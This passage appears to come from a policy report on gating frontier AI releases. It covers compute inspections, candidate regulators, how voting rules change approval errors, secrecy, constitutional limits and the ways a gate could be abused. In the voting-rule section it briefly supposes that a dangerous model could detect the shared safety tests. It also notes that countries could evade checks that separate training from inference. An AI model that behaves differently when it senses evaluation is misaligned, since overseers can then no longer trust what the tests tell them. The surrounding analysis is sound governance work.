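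The offer would appeal most to countries that can't get advanced chips any other way. China makes its own, rents and smuggles others, and has been able to buy some H200s legally since December 2025. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of these had arrived by November 2026. Belfield also warns that the plan becomes less attractive if developers find much more efficient training methods or learn to train well across separate sites. The estimates of falling training costs suggest that developers are already finding much more efficient methods.

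Other proposals would use inspections to enforce a pause in frontier training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a member of the campaign group PauseAI, combines a chip register with limits on chip production and on what the hardware can do. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would gather AI chips into declared data centres, where inspectors could watch them.

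Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into three parts: controlling known sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think inspectors could control known sites, because the operator could cut the power to any site whose activity inspectors couldn't determine. So few factories make new chips that inspectors could track those too, or governments could halt production. Finding hidden chips is the first part to fail as dangerous training comes to need less compute, yet the eight proposals they reviewed cover it less than control of known sites.

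Inspectors could fairly easily verify that a data centre had switched everything off, but a full shutdown would also end the services people already use. A pause on training alone would require inspectors to distinguish training from inference. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this, using features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, or sensors that measure things like power use. They expect that countries could get around all three until much more research is done. Experts who spoke to the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed about whether checks built into hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic thought these checks could be in large-scale production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought they were impossible.

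### Whether rivals would let inspectors in

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear weapons, each side let the other carry out on-site inspections, and there were hundreds in the first few years. But an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one. Someone with access to an AI data centre might be able to steal the model, and the same building might also be used for military work.

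Governments could reduce this risk by using measuring devices that both sides have examined, or testing models in neutral data centres that they build and guard together. Some recent chips can also run an agreed test on a model without showing the testers its weights. The UN board doubts that this protection would hold against every state's spies, so neither the United States nor China is likely to rely on it for its best models yet.

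They could more easily accept a declaration of every data centre above, say, 10 megawatts. Most of these sites are already visible by satellite, so a declaration would reveal little that a rival couldn't discover. Inspectors could then count chips and read power meters without seeing any code. Interviewing staff would be harder, because an international inspector could not reliably protect a Chinese or American engineer from that engineer's own government.

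Such a declaration would help only if it left out few chips. A country that concealed 50,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 58 days, so an inspection every six months could come too late. With 5,000 chips, the run would take about 19 months. Even if the Chinese government wanted to declare every chip, it might not know where they all were, because smuggled chips pass through a grey market with dozens of sellers and many private buyers.

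An inspectorate would also need someone to act on its findings. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto any punishment there. The most practical penalty would be to cut off a violator's supply of chips, which the United States and its allies control. China would then be accepting inspections to keep a supply that the United States could still cut off for other reasons. China would probably agree only if the treaty restricted American training as strictly as Chinese training and let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

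## Choosing who may refuse, and keeping that power lawful

Anyone who can refuse a frontier model's release can hold up a product worth billions of dollars, so companies and politicians will both try to influence them. The gatekeeper has to resist that influence, know enough to judge a model, and decide before a newer model makes the decision pointless, and no candidate does well on all three.

### Candidates in government, the courts and abroad

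Americans have usually tried to shield regulators from politics by creating independent commissions, whose members the president could not dismiss over policy disagreements. That protection ended on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove the members of such agencies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). An AI commission would be very unlikely to qualify for the exception the Court made for the Federal Reserve in a separate ruling that day. The Fed kept its independence because of its singular role in monetary policy, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*.

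In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) concludes that the current proposals all leave the final decision to a federal official whom the president can fire at will. Trump had just posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." A commission would still be harder to control than a single director, because the president might have to dismiss several people in public to get a particular decision.

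The NSA has expertise in hacking and can handle secrets, and its director already decides which models qualify for the voluntary federal review. But the agency works in secret, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had a good reason for refusing a model. It also breaks into foreign computers and was using Mythos itself in June, so it could be tempted to keep a model's best capabilities for its own use while everyone else waited.

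CAISI is the main civilian candidate. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would build a supervising agency around its testers and separate them from NIST, which writes standards and doesn't regulate. They would stay in the Commerce Department, which traditionally promotes industry. Smith noted in 2024 that the Energy Department has national laboratories, powerful computers and long experience with nuclear secrets, but Thomas thinks it lacks a regulatory culture. Sanders and Casar would instead create a cabinet-level department "to police the industry" (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would have a clear mission but start without staff or experience.

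Federal judges are the only American officials on this list whom a president can't fire. But they know little about AI and decide only the cases that somebody brings, so they are better suited to reviewing a decision than to making the first one. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a plan in which the government could block an unsafe model and its developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

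An international body could cover rivals in several countries, but its members would first have to agree on the rules. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist treating an American, industry-funded body as the judge of world standards. Google has suggested a looser arrangement, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. That would be quicker to set up, but a lenient country could approve a dangerous model for all the others.

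### An industry body under public supervision

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and can change its rules. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI, funded mostly by the industry. At first, developers would volunteer their models for up to 30 days of testing before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Only the second stage would be an external gate. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

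The body would oversee Hassabis's own company, so who sits on its board matters a great deal. He wants a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Thomas would prefer people with judgement and political skill. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas would keep a similar margin. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, and only the board could remove its members. That would give the board more protection from a president than any agency can now have.

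The body Thomas proposes would also test models that a developer uses only in-house, which most release reviews miss. A developer could appeal a decision to the board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. A levy on compute providers would pay for the staff, including engineers paid roughly $1 million a year each. Thomas doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much, which is his strongest argument for a private body.

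Industry money is also the plan's most obvious weakness. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026).

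Another objection is constitutional. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that people who enforce federal law must take office through the Constitution's appointment process, which usually involves the Senate, and that FINRA's officials never did. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument in court against FINRA itself. No court has abolished FINRA on this ground, but judges have limited its powers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an early ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, where a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. A judge might view a ban on a company's main AI model similarly.

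More government review would reduce this legal risk, but it would also slow the private body down, and speed is part of its appeal. Cato points out that American securities regulation has already moved toward more government review. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman wanted the government to hold its power in reserve and hope never to use it. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the private regulators' rules.

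Cato would therefore let private bodies test models but leave any decision to block one to a federal agency, or at least require the agency to review such decisions promptly. It would also divide the testing by subject, with one body for cybersecurity and another for biology, each under the agency that already works on that risk. The plan's weakness is that it returns the final decision to officials the president can fire. But if the private testers had to publish their findings, a president who wanted to block a model that had passed, or approve one that had failed, would have to do so openly.

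Gadinis prefers the model of international accounting standards. A private board, whose members gave up their ties to companies, writes the standards, and outside auditors check compliance. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions require the standards. This protects the rules from politicians, but someone with legal authority still has to stop a company that fails its audit.

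The industry body had made little progress by autumn. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration's version left open how the body would be funded and what it would test. A draft executive order to create one then circulated inside the government but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the Senate talks also stalled in late September.

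| Gatekeeper | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Accountability | Who might capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agency | Strong on hacking | Weak | Fast | Weak, because of secrecy | Officials who want the models themselves |
| Civilian testing body | Good, but few staff | Weak | Limited by staffing | Good if it publishes findings | The White House, or future employers |
| Commission | Would need building | Weaker since June 2026 | Slow | Good | The president's party, or industry |
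| Supervised industry body | Potentially the best | Strong against presidents, weaker against companies | Fast | Depends on the supervisor | Large developers |
| Courts | Weak | Strong | Slow, except for emergency orders | Public reasons and appeals | Hard to capture |
| International body | Could be strong | Depends on its members | Slow | Distant from voters | Powerful governments |
| Several bodies voting | Combined | Stronger if separately appointed | As slow as the votes it must wait for | Members can blame each other | Depends on the voting rule |

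### How a voting rule changes the errors

Suppose 90 safe models and 10 dangerous ones come up for approval, and three bodies examine each model. Each body wrongly refuses 5% of safe models and approves 20% of dangerous ones. Their mistakes are independent, so one body's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The table shows the average number of errors under different rules.

| Rule | Safe models refused | Dangerous models approved |
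|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Any one of three can refuse | 12.8 | 0.1 |
| Two of three must agree to refuse | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| All three must agree to refuse | Almost none | 4.9 |

A single veto is the safest rule. Compared with the two-vote rule, it stops about one more dangerous model but blocks about 12 more safe ones. On these figures, the veto is worth having if approving a dangerous model does more than about 13 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. That is surely true of a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but probably not of one that might write convincing spam.

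The independence assumption is optimistic, because all three bodies might use the same tests and a dangerous model might detect them. Suppose each body still misses 20% of dangerous models, but half of those are models that all three miss. The single veto then lets through about 10% of dangerous models instead of 0.8%. Three bodies are therefore much more useful if they look at different evidence. One could test the model, another could inspect the developer's security, and a third could interview the developer's staff.

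The voting rule also determines how many bodies a company has to influence. Under a single veto, a developer can block a rival by winning over one body, but must win over all three to get a dangerous model approved. If the gate fails closed, a missed deadline has the same effect as a refusal. If each body misses its deadline 10% of the time, lateness alone would hold up 27% of models under a single veto, compared with about 3% under the two-vote rule.

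A reasonable compromise would let any one body pause a release for two weeks but require two votes to extend the pause. An unjustified pause would then usually delay a safe model by two weeks. This would work only if the other bodies used that time to examine the evidence behind the pause. Otherwise they would vote as before and approve the same dangerous models a little later.

### Fair procedure and the unpublished US framework

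Before a company spends a billion dollars on a model, it should be able to find out which law lets the gatekeeper refuse approval and what the model must do to pass. If the gatekeeper refuses, the company should get written reasons by a fixed date and be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the decision. Similar models from different companies should face the same tests, and legislators should see enough of the results to tell whether they do.

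The US framework of August 2026 falls well short of this. Its criteria are secret, and the order behind it creates no power to refuse and no right to an answer. Conner pointed out that the public doesn't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed its unpublished framework with selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. This lets large companies prepare for tests that start-ups have to guess at. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that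 another administration might have acted as this one did in June. But it wants disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

The administration has said little in public to defend the secrecy, though there is a good case for part of it. If the questions are secret, developers can't tune their models to them. Publishing the results can also be dangerous, because attackers could learn what to try from a report that a model can break into a certain kind of power station.

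These arguments justify hiding test questions and technical findings, but not the rules of the procedure. Publishing the list of risks under review, the deadline, the responsible official's name and how to appeal would not help hackers. Nguyen and colleagues recommend three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous abilities. They want these levels set from the start because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

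Legislation could supply most of what is missing. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test is vague, but companies can read it and dispute it. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on an online forum, the bill would also require Congress's own auditors to report every year on whether private AI auditors remain independent of the industry. Cato would add fixed deadlines for agency review, a single federal court for appeals, and a rule on whether a company may release its model with temporary safeguards while it waits. The AI Kill Switch Act's five-day limit for reconsidering an order shows that even emergency powers can have such deadlines.

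### Statutory authority, free speech and the right to compute

An approval requirement based on an old statute is easy to challenge in court. American courts once had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but since 2024 they have decided the meaning for themselves. *Governing AI Without Agencies* lists this change as one reason regulators have lost leverage over companies. A new statute that clearly gives someone the power to refuse a model would remove this ground for challenge, but it would not settle whether that power violates free speech.

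American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone can hear it. The closest precedent for AI is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the requirement that he get an export licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before it could do so. The panel's reasoning is therefore not binding, but its objection to official discretion applies closely to a secret framework.

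Supporters of a gate can reply that they want to regulate what a model does, such as breaking into a hospital's network, and not the opinions it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the code did. This argument is strong for agents' actions and for access to a hosted model's hacking capabilities. It is weaker for the publication of open weights, which looks more like what Bernstein wanted to do, and it fails if officials demand changes to a model's political answers.

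Even a licence for speech can be lawful if the procedure is strict enough. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that a censor must quickly either grant a licence or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. This conflicts with failing closed, because a censor can't ban a film by never answering. If courts applied the same rule to AI models, a gatekeeper could hold back a release without answering for a short, fixed period, but would then have to persuade a judge to extend it. Gates on bank payments or chip exports raise much less of a speech problem and could fail closed for as long as necessary.

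Some states have gone further than the federal Constitution. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, requires that government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire, have proposed similar protections.

A Montana county that required a permit for every large training run would have to meet this test, but the federal government would not, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Even a state permit requirement might pass the test. Preventing an epidemic is about as compelling an interest as a government can have, and Montana's act already requires a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure. The state would find it harder to show that the requirement was narrowly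 tailored, because a compute threshold covers many harmless models. A requirement limited to models with a demonstrated dangerous skill would have a much better chance in court.

### When the gate itself concentrates power

A government that controls access to powerful AI can use that control for political or personal gain. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that, before an election, names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" but not the Democratic National Committee. The Republicans would then have months of access to a better model for writing advertisements or finding persuadable voters. A president could also approve a model from a company in which his family had invested and hold back its competitor's. Both cases are hypothetical, but nothing the government has published would rule them out.

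Retaliation would be harder to prove. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models while the company was in a separate legal fight with the Pentagon. The timing doesn't show that the fight caused the restriction, and officials did have a jailbreak to worry about. But without published criteria, it is hard for outsiders to tell an honest refusal from a dishonest one.

Political pressure over what a model says may leave no record. The Trump administration has already issued an order against what it calls "woke AI", and the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly make political demands in return for approving a model. A developer might also soften its model's answers about the president without being asked, to avoid trouble in the next review.

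Different abuses need different safeguards.

| Abuse | Safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for allies | Published rules for choosing early users, and a public list of them | Officials may classify part of the list |
| Retaliation | The same tests for every company, written reasons and a fast appeal | A short delay may end before a court rules |
| Political demands | A law that limits conditions to listed dangers and makes every condition public | Developers may censor themselves |
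| Informal threats | A public record of every request to delay or change a model | Phone calls |
| Endless emergency orders | Automatic expiry | Officials may issue a new order |
| Large developers blocking rivals | An independent majority on the board, and appeals to a public agency | Independent members may later take industry jobs |

Congress would find it hard to override an executive restriction. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Automatic expiry works better. If an emergency restriction lapsed after 30 days unless Congress renewed it, a president who wanted to punish a company for longer would need a majority in both houses. But a deadlocked Congress could let a justified restriction lapse,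 so a court should be able to extend it briefly if the government shows that the danger remains.

States can also limit abuse of a federal gate. The Senate negotiators discussed stopping states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, which would spare developers from conflicting rules. ARI wants Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. If Congress overrides the states and the federal gatekeeper then approves a friend's dangerous model, no state would have the power to object. Letting every state refuse a model would create 50 vetoes and far more wrongful refusals than three bodies would produce. It would be better to let the federal body decide on releases and let states keep their disclosure laws, so that a favoured company would still have to report its risks to officials who don't work for the president.
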